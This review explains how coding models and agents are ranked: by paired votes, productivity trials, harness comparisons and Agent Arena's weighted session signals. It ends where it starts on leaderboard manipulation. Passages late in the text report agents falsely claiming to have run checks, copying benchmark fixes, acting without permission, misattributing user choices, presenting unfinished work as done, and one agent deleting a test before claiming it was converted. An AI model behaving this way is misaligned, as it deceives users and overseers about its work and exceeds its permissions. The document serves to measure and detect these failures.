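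The results appear only after both programs have finished running, so speed doesn't influence the vote. Voters choose from the same four buttons as in Chatbot Arena. They can also separately judge correctness, efficiency, clarity of explanation, ease of maintenance and interface design, but the ranking uses only the overall vote.

The platform opened in February 2025 with ten models and in five months collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models using only the 4,731 votes in which the user had exchanged at least two rounds of messages and run the code. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini came first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B came last. Some votes came from 15 volunteers with programming experience, whom the researchers recruited and asked to try varied prompts.

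Many requests don't name a programming language, so one model may answer with a web page and the other with a Python program. The vote then depends on the choice of tool as well as the quality of the code. To check whether this affected the ranking, Zhuo and colleagues recalculated it using only battles in which both programs ran in the same environment. The leaders and the bottom group stayed the same.

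The platform also can't compare models on work in a large existing project, because it instructs them to put everything in a single file that runs on its own. Its results for less common languages are based on very little data. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest win rate in Rust, but a model needed only three conversations in a language to appear in that comparison. Such results are weak evidence against Copilot Arena's finding that programming language makes little difference.

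### How thoroughly people test

BigCodeArena recorded how people used the running programs. Of 5,557 sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In React apps, the average session had about six clicks and twelve key presses. That is enough to find out whether a program starts and its basic functions work, but not to try many unusual inputs.

The standard a user applies can shift during a conversation. One user asked for an event planner and tested it by picking a date, entering a time and a video link, and saving an event with a placeholder name. In the next message, the user complained that the interface was boring and asked for emoji, graphics and brighter colors. Before voting, the user had judged both whether the app worked and whether it was fun to look at.

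To check how reliable the votes were, Zhuo and colleagues had two programmers with more than five years of experience judge 470 of the 4,731 conversations again. They ran all the code, could spend up to ten minutes on each comparison and didn't know how the original voter had chosen. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the original voters.

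This is good evidence that the votes weren't arbitrary. It may overstate the reliability of a typical crowd, because the sample included votes from the recruited volunteers and left out everyone who had voted without running the code. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to pairs of programs that both worked but handled inputs and error messages differently, so the verdict depended on which parts someone happened to try.

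### What running the code changes

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people often misjudge code they have only read. As an example, they show two photo gallery programs that look equally plausible as text. When run, one displays an attractive grid of pictures and the other is clearly worse.

They tested this with AI judges rather than by having one group of people read the code and another run it. Fifteen models tried to predict each human vote as A, B or a tie, first from the code alone and then with the program's output, error messages and screenshots.

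| AI judge | Correct with code only | Correct with code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The results helped 13 of the 15 judges. The two InternVL models got worse, which Zhuo and colleagues take as a sign that some models handle a mix of text and images poorly. The improvement was especially large for diagrams, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. Diagram code is a list of boxes and arrows, and it is hard to tell from the list whether the picture will be clear.

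The human voters had seen the programs run, so a judge that also saw the results should have predicted their votes more easily. The experiment therefore shows that voters responded to things that are hard to see in the code. Finding out whether running the code made their choices more correct would require an independent check of which program was better. Even with the results, the best judge was wrong about a third of the time, probably in part because it saw only the opening screen, while the voters could click through the app.

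The rankings offer only indirect evidence. BigCodeArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding category, where voters usually see only text, and 0.50 with WebDev Arena. The correlation with WebDev Arena rose to 0.68 when only BigCodeArena's web page votes were used. This suggests that the type of task affects the ranking at least as much as being able to run the code does, but all these correlations are imprecise because there are so few models.

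The table compares careful voting on the three kinds of platform. It leaves out Agent Arena, which has ranked coding agents since June 2026 without relying on paired votes.

| | Copilot Arena | Code Arena | BigCodeArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit compared | A code suggestion, up to 20 lines by default | A web app | A program and what it does when it runs |
| Context available to the voter | Their own file and their knowledge of the project | Their request, a live preview and the source files | Their request, the code, its output and any errors |
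| Cost of a careful vote | Reading two suggestions in the middle of other work; the median vote took 7 seconds | Trying every feature of both apps, with several accounts and return visits for some full-stack apps | Running and testing both programs; experts could take up to 10 minutes |
| What stays invisible | Whether the code works when the program runs, and whether it survives later edits | Security holes, lost data and, unless the voter reads the source, messy code | Failures on inputs nobody tried, and how the code would fit into a larger project |

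## What programmers' votes measure well and badly

A vote for one of two programs can reflect at least four qualities: how the result looks and feels, how well it fits the request, whether it works correctly, and how much trouble it will cause later through repairs, security flaws and upkeep. Voters can observe some of these much more easily than others, even in a program as small as the photo-renaming script.

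| Quality | Example in the renaming script | Can the voter observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look and feel | It shows clear messages while it runs | Yes, within seconds |
| Fit to the request | It uses the date of the photograph, not the date someone copied the file | Usually, because the voter knows what they wanted |
| Correctness | Two photographs taken in the same second both survive | Only by running the script on such a case |
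| Later costs | Someone else can change the naming rule next year | Almost never |

A voter who checks only the first two qualities may still pick the more correct program, because a model that understands requests well may also write better code. Asking the model whether its code works is unreliable. Arena reported in October 2026 that even frontier agents sometimes claim to have run checks they never performed. Researchers have to measure both preference and performance to find out how closely one tracks the other.

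### Preference and speed in RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both in the same people. Its 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as possible. One group worked without AI and took an average of 400 seconds per task. Each of the others had one model, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

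| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

People seemed to work faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama model, yet they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it less helpful. In their comments, many complained that its suggestions ignored the code already in the file or used the wrong programming language. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. These problems may explain why people liked it less.

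In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers' preferences did not reflect one real difference between models, but they did favor the best of the three. These data support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that preferences do not correlate with programmers' performance. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The best evidence of a mismatch comes from the chat groups, where people finished tasks 23% faster with the larger model (95% interval 3% to 39%) but copied its code no more often. GPT-3.5, however, came first on every measure in the table.

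These programmers also never compared two models. Someone who accepts few suggestions may be hard to please, whereas in a battle the same person judges both answers. RealHumanEval therefore tests acceptance rates, which many companies track, more directly than it tests arena votes.

The study also suggests that whether programmers keep a suggestion is a better signal than whether they accept it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the file, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order by speed. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, and Copilot Arena would count that acceptance as a vote.

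### Feeling faster and being faster

Experienced developers can misjudge even whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

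The trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't test whether people can choose the better of two models. If every model makes work feel faster than it is by the same amount, the illusion doesn't affect which model people vote for. It would distort a ranking only if it were stronger with some models than with others, perhaps because they write a lot of plausible code quickly.

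The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these results an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps, because the people and tasks that benefit most were often missing:

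- Some developers refused to take part because half of their tasks would have to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.
- Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

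The first three problems probably make AI look less useful than it is, and METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 20% speedup after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, but it uses assumptions chosen to favor large gains.

It is also unclear whether developers still overestimate how much AI helps them as much as they did in early 2025. As of May 2026, METR (2026) knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared belief with measurement for the same people and the same quantity. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, collected only beliefs. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the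 earlier mismatch, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

METR illustrates the difference between speed and value with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but isn't important to the project. In a battle between two such dashboards, voters would pick the better one, but their votes wouldn't show whether anyone needed a dashboard.

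### Costs that arrive after the vote

Some of the burden of AI-written code falls on people who never vote, such as the colleagues who review it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites activity data from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. By May 2026, the data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed change to shared code) had all grown several times faster than those gains.

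These figures don't prove that AI caused the extra bugs, because teams that adopted it may also have taken on larger or riskier changes. They also don't compare models, so they can't show whether the models that win battles cause fewer problems later. To find out, researchers could wait a few months, ask new programmers to make the same change to both apps from a battle, and record the time taken and the faults introduced. A security specialist could check the same pairs for flaws. Votes appeal partly because such a study would be slow and expensive.

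### Code Arena beside tests that run the code

Correctness is easier to study because many benchmarks run a model's code and check the result. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects in which a model must fix a reported problem. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran several current models on the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) used 80 private tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, some from code repositories and some from recent programming contests.

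The table sets these results beside IT之家's copies of Arena's rankings. The model settings don't always match, so only large differences mean much.

| Models | Place by votes | Result when the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2nd and 23rd in web development, November | 36–38 and 20–27 of 45 tasks |
| HY4 Preview and GLM-5.3 Flash | 12th and 15th in web development, September | 21–26 and 18–22 of 45 tasks |
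| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 8th and 28th in chat coding, September | 50.0% and 54.4% of runs in the same harness |

The votes and the hard tasks clearly agree on the first pair. Opus 5.5 had a rating of 1,819 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,658, a gap at which Opus should win about 72 of 100 decisive votes. Opus also solved far more of the hard tasks. Almost any reasonable measure will put a much stronger model ahead. The two measures also agree on the second pair, though less clearly.

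The third pair is a reversal, but both gaps are small. Twenty places on the chat coding list amounted to only 14 rating points, which means the higher-ranked model would be expected to win 52 times in 100. The other gap, 4.4 percentage points over 80 tasks, is only three or four tasks and could be luck. GPT-5.5 also did well on Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks in programming, science and other fields, leading with 25.6% when run in OpenAI's Codex. It may well be better at long tasks with tools than its rank among chat models implies.

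Another apparent conflict involves GPT-6.2 Astra, which was fifth in web development in November, within three points of the models just above and below it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed it first overall on the paper's new benchmark of professional work but called it bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field if evenly spread, so a weak result in one field is not very precise. A model could also be good at building a small web app from scratch and still struggle with an existing codebase.

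Voters who ignore correctness don't explain every reversal, because Arena's own lists differ from each other almost as much. In early September, IT之家 showed Claude Opus 4.7 (High) first for coding in chat but outside the top ten for web development, and Claude Opus 5 (Max) third for web development but outside the top ten for coding in chat. Both lists came from people's votes, so the difference must come largely from the tasks, the harness and who was voting.

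Appearance can also change how models rank on similar tasks. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 overtook Claude Fable 5 on the HTML ranking of Design Arena, a rival platform. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, credits GLM-5.2's reliable use of familiar page designs. On Code Arena that month, Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by 61 points, enough to win about 59 of 100 decisive votes. A polished template helps most when the request is for a single page, while Code Arena also includes apps that need more functionality.

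None of these comparisons can show how often voters pick the program that works, because the tests and the votes cover different programs. Measuring that would require writing tests for the requests visitors made and running them on both apps from each battle.

### How much of a result belongs to the model

Both votes and tests measure a model together with its harness. In *HarnessTax* (September 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues at Berkeley and Arena tried to find out how much the harness matters. They ran seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in each of three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Pi, an open-source program.

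Every combination attempted the same 60 tasks, 30 from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of fairly self-contained bug fixes, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line jobs. Each combination attempted each task three times, with a limit of 100 turns per attempt. Pan and colleagues calculated costs from token use and a fixed price list from September 1, so discounts and subscriptions could not affect the comparison. Changing the harness barely changed the success rate, but it changed the cost of similar results by up to a factor of five.

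This supports the view that the model deserves most of the credit when an agent produces working code. Arena sells model evaluations, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and it gave the study access to the models. The sample of thirty tasks per benchmark is also small. Liu and Han calculate that even with 45 tasks, researchers would detect a difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time.

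But independent studies found much the same. As a control, Liu and Han ran the same model in the same harness twice. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning one harness. Arjmandi tested whether models do better in their own developer's harness than in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 did 1.25 percentage points worse and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better, both well within the margin of error. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

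Averages can hide the fact that a harness suits some models better than others. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, OpenCode, an open-source harness, scored 8 to 9 points lower than two others with Qwen3.8-27B. This seems to be partly because it didn't continue replies that had reached the output limit. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two. Even a platform that runs every model in the same harness may therefore favor the models that happen to work well with it.

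By contrast, *How good is your harness?* finds from Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. The range of harnesses probably explains much of the disagreement. *HarnessTax* compared three established products, whereas a public leaderboard can include experimental or badly connected harnesses. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% when minimally connected to a benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. The choice among well-built harnesses may matter little for success, but a poor harness can greatly lower a good model's score.

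Voters may prefer one harness to another even if both lead to equally correct code. *ShellBench* (2026) compared five harnesses on everyday tasks and also found that the choice of harness had little effect on success, but the agents behaved quite differently. In Claude Code, models read 61% more text from files than their own average across harnesses and rewrote their answers 53% more often. The median run took 1.3 minutes in Pi and 2.9 minutes in OpenClaw.

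Code Arena's visitors watch the agents work, so they could reward a harness for seeming quick or thorough. *HarnessTax* measured only success and cost, so it can't rule this out. An experiment could settle the question by running a model against itself in two harnesses, with visitors voting as usual. Until then, the tests are better evidence that the model is responsible for working code than that it is responsible for the votes.

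### What votes capture that tests miss

One weakness of tests that execute code is that agents can look up the answers when the tests are public. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects. The researchers had to discard those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. Votes avoid this problem when visitors invent their own requests, such as a seating planner for a cousin's wedding, because there is no official fix to find.

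Fixed tests also become less able to separate the best models as scores approach 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 93% and 95% of 391 SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the harness, so a better model could score at most 5 to 7 percentage points higher. Ratings from battles have no maximum, so they can still separate strong models. On Code Arena in November, Opus 5.5 was 76 points ahead of the tenth-placed model, which was also very capable. With that lead, Opus 5.5 would be expected to win about 61 of every 100 battles between the two.

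Models with higher test scores don't always help people much more. In RealHumanEval, the chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, but people who used it were only about 8% faster, with an uncertainty interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. Test scores tended to rank models roughly by how much they helped, but the size of a lead was a poor guide to the time saved.

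Votes are best at measuring the look and feel of an interface. If most people who open two versions of a bakery's website prefer one, that is good evidence that it is the better design, and it is hard to imagine a test result that would outweigh their preference. Epoch AI describes the skill that web development votes measure as making an appealing application that works as the user intended. A test can check whether the application works as intended if someone writes down what the user wanted, but it is little help in judging whether the application is appealing.

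Users also have requirements they don't think to write down. A person who asks for a photo-renaming script probably wants to check the new names before anything changes, and may realize this only when one script offers a preview and the other doesn't. Both scripts would pass tests written from the original request. Arjmandi's results include a similar gap between passing tests and being useful. The system stopped 81 runs at the time limit, and 22 of them had already produced code that passed the tests. Those 22 count as correct, but a user would have seen an agent still working when time ran out.

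Votes reflect such requirements only when the voter notices them. If customers of the members-only shop can read each other's orders, a security test is far more likely to find the fault than a hundred visitors who each try the shop with one account.

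## Ranking coding agents by approvals, corrections and error logs

Battles are practical when two programs take a few minutes to build and try, but coding agents now often work much longer. On November 22, 2026, the median coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 took an hour and cost $33.11, according to Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). A battle between two such agents would require paying for both and checking both projects. Agent Arena, which Arena launched on June 4, 2026, ranks agents without battles. Each user works with one agent, and Arena compares models by how their sessions go.

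### Why paired votes suit long sessions poorly

Suppose the visitor with the photographs now wants a family photo website with logins and captions, and spends an afternoon and 60 messages on it. In a battle, each message would go to two agents. After a few turns, one agent might be storing the captions in a database and the other in the image files. The instruction "Add a column for the place" would then make sense only for the first. The visitor could write separate instructions for each agent, but then the agents would no longer be doing the same task.

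Early mistakes can make the projects differ even more. In an engineering article on evaluating agents, Anthropic explains that agents change their environment as they work, so mistakes can spread and compound. An agent that misreads a file in its fourth step may base the next fifty steps on that error. A vote at the end would show which project turned out better, but it would reduce an afternoon of approvals, complaints and failed commands to a single win or loss.

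Some tasks also shouldn't be run twice. Arena says that since October 27, users have been able to connect Agent Mode, where the sessions take place, to Gmail, Google Drive and other services. If two agents carried out the same request, a client could get the same email twice. Arena does use battles within Agent Mode for images, because a user can compare two pictures at a glance.

### One agent, chosen at random

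A user types a request and can upload files or connect a GitHub repository. Arena then randomly picks the "orchestrator", the main model that selects which tools to call. The orchestrator can search the web, write files, generate images, ask the user questions and run bash commands in a sandbox. The user never learns which model it was, even after giving feedback, according to Arena's guide to Agent Mode (2026).

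People gave these agents 160,480 tasks in one week before the ranking launched (Arena, 2026). Writing code accounted for 17.5% of the tasks and debugging for 8.9%, together about 42,000 tasks. Research, planning, and image or video work each made up between 10% and 11%. The agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code that week, and 41.1% of the 128,244 sessions involved at least one bash command.

In one long session, a person spent 162 turns on the control system of a simulated underwater vehicle, and the agent made 494 tool calls, according to Arena. Programming made up 53.2% of the 3,467 sessions with the most tool calls, twice its share of all tasks.

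People tend to hand over a whole job and then take back some control. In their opening message, 45% asked for a finished product and another 14% told the agent to work on its own. After the first reply, 50% took back control and 22% handed over more. Their follow-up messages therefore contain a lot of evidence about what the agent got wrong.

### The four signals

Arena uses the term "signal" for each kind of evidence it takes from a session. Explicit feedback is a verdict the user gives by pressing a button. Implicit feedback comes from what the user writes or does while working. Environmental feedback, such as an error message after a failed command, comes from the computer the agent is using. Four signals have counted toward the ranking since November 18, 2026.

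| Signal | Where the evidence comes from | How Arena scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Explicit: the approve and disapprove buttons | The user's last verdict on a task decides whether it succeeded |
| Praise against complaint | Implicit: the user's messages | A task succeeds if praise outnumbers complaints |
| Steerability | Implicit: the user's corrections and replies | Every agent turn that Arena can judge counts, and repeated corrections weigh more than one that the agent resolves immediately |
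| Bash reliability | Environmental: commands and their results, read by an AI judge | Failures per command, counting only those the agent caused |

Suppose an agent is writing the photo-renaming script. Its first test command fails because the agent mistyped an option, and the next four work. The user then writes, "No, use the date I took the photo." The agent changes the script, and the user replies, "Perfect, exactly what I needed," and presses approve.

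This task counts as a success for task completion and for praise. For steerability, one of the agent's turns needed a correction and the user accepted another. Its bash failure rate is one in five.

The wording of a message can change the result. If the user had written, "This is broken, you used the wrong date," the message would be a complaint as well as a correction. The task would then have one complaint and one expression of praise, so it would no longer count as a success on the praise measure, even though the agent did the same work. Software, presumably a language model, has to sort these messages because there are more than 100,000 tasks a week.

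Scoring Bash reliability also requires interpretation. A command normally returns an exit code of zero if it succeeds. However, a search that correctly finds nothing can return a nonzero code, and a chain of commands may return only the last one's code, which can hide an earlier error. Arena says it has therefore used an AI judge since October to consider what each command was for, what happened, what caused any error and whether the agent fixed it within the same command. A mistyped option counts against the agent, but a fault in the sandbox doesn't.

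Counting failures per command gives a model credit for sessions without any errors. It could also favor agents that run many easy commands. An agent with two failures in ten commands has a failure rate of 20%. If it also listed the files in its folder thirty times without a failure, the rate would drop to 5%.

### From sessions to a treatment effect

Arena views the choice of model as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and estimates how much that choice changes each signal. For a simple signal, the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every session has one potential outcome for each model, which is the value Y would take if that model handled the session. Arena observes only one of these outcomes, because only one model handles each session.

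The treatment effect compares a model with a baseline mix of models, in which Arena typically gives every model the same share:

effect of model t = average of (outcome with model t − outcome with a model from the baseline mix)

Nobody can calculate this for a single session. But because Arena assigns models at random, the users and tasks that one model gets are on average like those that the others get. The missing outcomes can therefore come from other people's sessions:

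effect of model t = average outcome in sessions with model t − average outcome under the baseline mix

Arena doesn't give every model the same number of sessions, so it weights each one:

weight of a session = model's share in the baseline mix / model's chance of being drawn for that session

Both averages are weighted, so Arena adds up weight × outcome and divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose three models handle 1,000 sessions and succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of them.

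| Model | Success rate | Sessions | Weight | Sessions after weighting | Effect against uniform baseline | Difference from raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 500 | 0.67 | 333 | +10 points | +7 points |
| B | 60% | 300 | 1.11 | 333 | 0 points | −3 points |
| C | 50% | 200 | 1.67 | 333 | −10 points | −13 points |

The raw success rate over all 1,000 sessions is 63%, which is higher than it would be if the best model hadn't handled half of them. Weighting the three models equally gives an average of 60%. Model B's success rate is also 60%, so it is exactly average among the three, but it looks below average when compared with the raw rate.

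With only 1,000 sessions, the 95% margins of error are about 4 points for A and 5 for B and C. They would be wider if a few people had contributed many of the sessions, since one person's sessions are likely to be similar.

#### What the weights correct

In this example, the weights move all three scores by the same 3 points, so the order stays the same. The weights can affect the order when a model's chance of selection changes over time. Suppose A and B are equally good. Both succeed in 80% of sessions in June but only 60% in July, because users bring harder tasks. Of the 1,000 sessions each month, A gets 800 in June and 200 in July, and B gets the rest.

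Without weights, A's success rate is 76% and B's is 64%, only because more of A's results came from the easy month. Weighting June and July equally for each model gives both 70%.

As with votes, weights can't make up for missing sessions. If B had launched in July, it would have no June sessions and a success rate of 60%, while ordinary weighting would still give A 70%. The condition that every option must have some chance of selection is called positivity, and Ma and colleagues rely on it in their method for estimating missing comparisons.

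Arena reduces this problem with further weights that shrink as sessions get older. Its announcement gives no rate of decay, but suppose a session's weight halves after a month. A's June sessions would count half as much as its July ones, and its success rate would fall from 70% to about 67%. B would still look worse than it is, but by less. A faster decay keeps the ranking current but effectively uses fewer sessions, so the margins of error grow.

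#### Combining the signals

Arena estimates the effect on each signal separately, then averages these effects equally to get a score it calls net improvement. For example, effects of +12, +6, −2 and +4 points would give a model a net improvement of +5. In the first ranking, scores ran from +10.7% for GPT-5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. By August 13, Claude Opus 5 (High) had a score of +12.19% in a ranking of 49 models based on 1,793,983 sessions (Arena, 2026). Because the score also includes complaints, corrections and failed commands, it doesn't mean that users completed 12% more tasks with that model.

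Since November 18, Arena has anchored its scores to a set of established models and published them on a different scale. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led the November 22 Coding Index, which covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models, with 1,487 points. No one compared two agents to produce these scores, so the 107-point lead over second place can't be read as a share of battles won, even though the scores look like Bradley–Terry ratings.

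The formula can also estimate the separate effects of several parts of an agent at once. Arena could randomly vary the instructions, tools or harness as well as the model, then multiply the weights for the different parts. So far it has published effects only for the orchestrator. Separate averages for models and harnesses would miss mismatches between the two, like those Liu and Han found with OpenCode.

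### Failures that users don't notice

An agent can get approval for work it didn't finish. Arena found that agents covered every part of a multi-part request in 58% of cases, left one part incomplete in 34% and silently dropped one in 8%. A user who overlooks the missing part may praise the result and press approve, which would improve two of the four signals.

On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced a separate ranking, the Alignment Index, for failures in which an agent acts without permission or misleads the user. It looks for three of them:

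- An unauthorized action goes beyond the user's request or permission. If someone asks whether a newsletter has a date yet and the agent schedules it, that counts as a failure, because the user asked only for information.
- False attribution means crediting the user with something the user didn't say or choose. An agent offers options A and B, the user says "Continue", and the agent claims that the user chose A.
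- Deceptive completion means presenting unfinished work as finished. If a user asks for slides covering all eight points in some notes, handing over slides with seven counts as a failure even if the agent never says "done".

The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. If the sessions were evenly spread, each model had about 3,300. That is enough sessions to measure a 2% failure rate to within about half a percentage point, provided the judge recognizes failures correctly.

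On November 17, Arena changed how it detects failures. It had relied on users to object, according to its notes on Releasebot. Now AI judges from several labs independently read each sampled session in full, including the agent's tool calls and their results, and a session counts as a failure only if a majority of the judges agree. The new method found more failures in most models, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

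Reading full sessions is a clear improvement, because users can't object to a deleted file they don't know about. The benefit of majority voting depends on why judges make mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly flags 10% of innocent sessions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly flag only 2.8% of those sessions. But voting won't help if all three misunderstand the same kind of request.

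Even an error rate of 2.8% is high when real failures are rare. If 2% of sessions contained a failure and the judges caught nearly all of them, more than half of the flagged sessions would still contain no failure. The ranking might not change, since the errors could affect every model equally, but they would greatly exaggerate how often agents misbehave.

Some severe failures are about this rare in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to study 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from the AI research organization Transluce. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained a severe case of the agent overselling its success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of the agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert to a new format and then reported that it had converted the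 tests.

### What random assignment secures

Zhang warns that these data can't reliably compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. If people gave the hardest jobs to the model they trusted most, it could have the highest failure rate and still be the best. Agent Arena assigns models at random, so no model is systematically given harder jobs, vaguer requests or more impatient users. It also hides the model's name, as in a battle, so reputation can't influence users' judgments. If two models with many sessions differ clearly on a signal, the difference is therefore very likely due to the models themselves.

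This conclusion applies to models running with Arena's tools, instructions and users. A company whose programmers use another harness would have to assume that the same model also works best there. The results of *HarnessTax* make that assumption more plausible for success than for cost.

#### Users who leave without a verdict

Random assignment makes the users who start with each model comparable, but not the users who stay to rate it. When an agent finishes, the site asks the user to give feedback before continuing or to choose "keep working", but someone who has given up can close the page without doing either.

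Suppose models A and B each handle 1,000 sessions and satisfy 600 users. 40% of A's users give a verdict, whether or not they are satisfied. 40% of B's satisfied users give one, but only 10% of its dissatisfied users do, perhaps because they had already waited an hour for a poor result.

| | Approvals | Disapprovals | No verdict | Success rate among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 | 160 | 600 | 60% |
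| Model B | 240 | 40 | 720 | 86% |

B looks far better, although it satisfied exactly as many people. More sessions would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. Ma and colleagues explicitly make an assumption, "missing at random", that rules out this kind of error. Here it would mean that, once known differences are accounted for, whether a user gives a verdict doesn't depend on what the verdict would be.

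That assumption is doubtful for someone who leaves in frustration. The other signals can help, since a frustrated user may complain before leaving, but they miss users who leave silently. Arena could make the problem easier to judge by publishing the share of each model's tasks that have a verdict. Similar shares across models would be reassuring, though not proof, and very different ones would be a reason to distrust the task completion scores.

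If a response is likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch to another model so that the user can continue. The user's final approval is then partly for the replacement's work. Excluding these sessions would make an unreliable model look better, because its worst failures would be missing from its record. Counting the switch as a failure of the original model would avoid both problems. Arena's guide doesn't specify how the ranking treats these sessions.

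#### Errors by the judge

A judge that errs at random, and equally often for every model, mostly makes the differences between models look smaller. Suppose two models succeed in 70% and 50% of cases, and the judge mislabels 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The measured rates would be 66% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order is still correct.

Errors that depend on the model are more serious because they can reverse the ranking. One model might explain each command in a comment, which helps the judge recognize a deliberate test. Another might write equally good commands without comments and have more of them marked as failures. Random assignment can't remove this bias, because the difference comes from the models. People would have to check a sample of each model's sessions and compare the judge's error rates across models.

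#### Four signals with equal weight

Arena gives each signal a quarter of the total but doesn't explain why. In the percentage scores, completing one more task in a hundred counted as much as avoiding one more failed command in a hundred. Most users would probably care much more about the task, because an agent that mistypes a command and corrects it two seconds later may cause them no trouble.

Equal weights also don't give the signals equal influence on the ranking. If models differed by 30 points on praise but by only 5 on bash reliability, praise would largely decide which model came first. Task completion, praise and steerability all depend on whether the user was satisfied, so one very pleased user can improve a model's score on all three.

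The ranking on the Coding Index depends on how the signals are weighted. Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 overall, but only 4 points ahead on task completion, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat them both. Someone who cares only about whether users approved the finished work would put Sonnet first. The median task cost $8.38 with Sonnet, about a quarter of the cost with Fable, and none of the four signals includes price.

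## How private testing, training on feedback and manipulated votes move rankings

A developer that tests several unreleased models on Arena can choose which one's score the public sees, and it can train its next model on what it learned from the tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these practices, together with Arena's choices about which models to show and retire, had distorted the ranking. They studied about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary ones.

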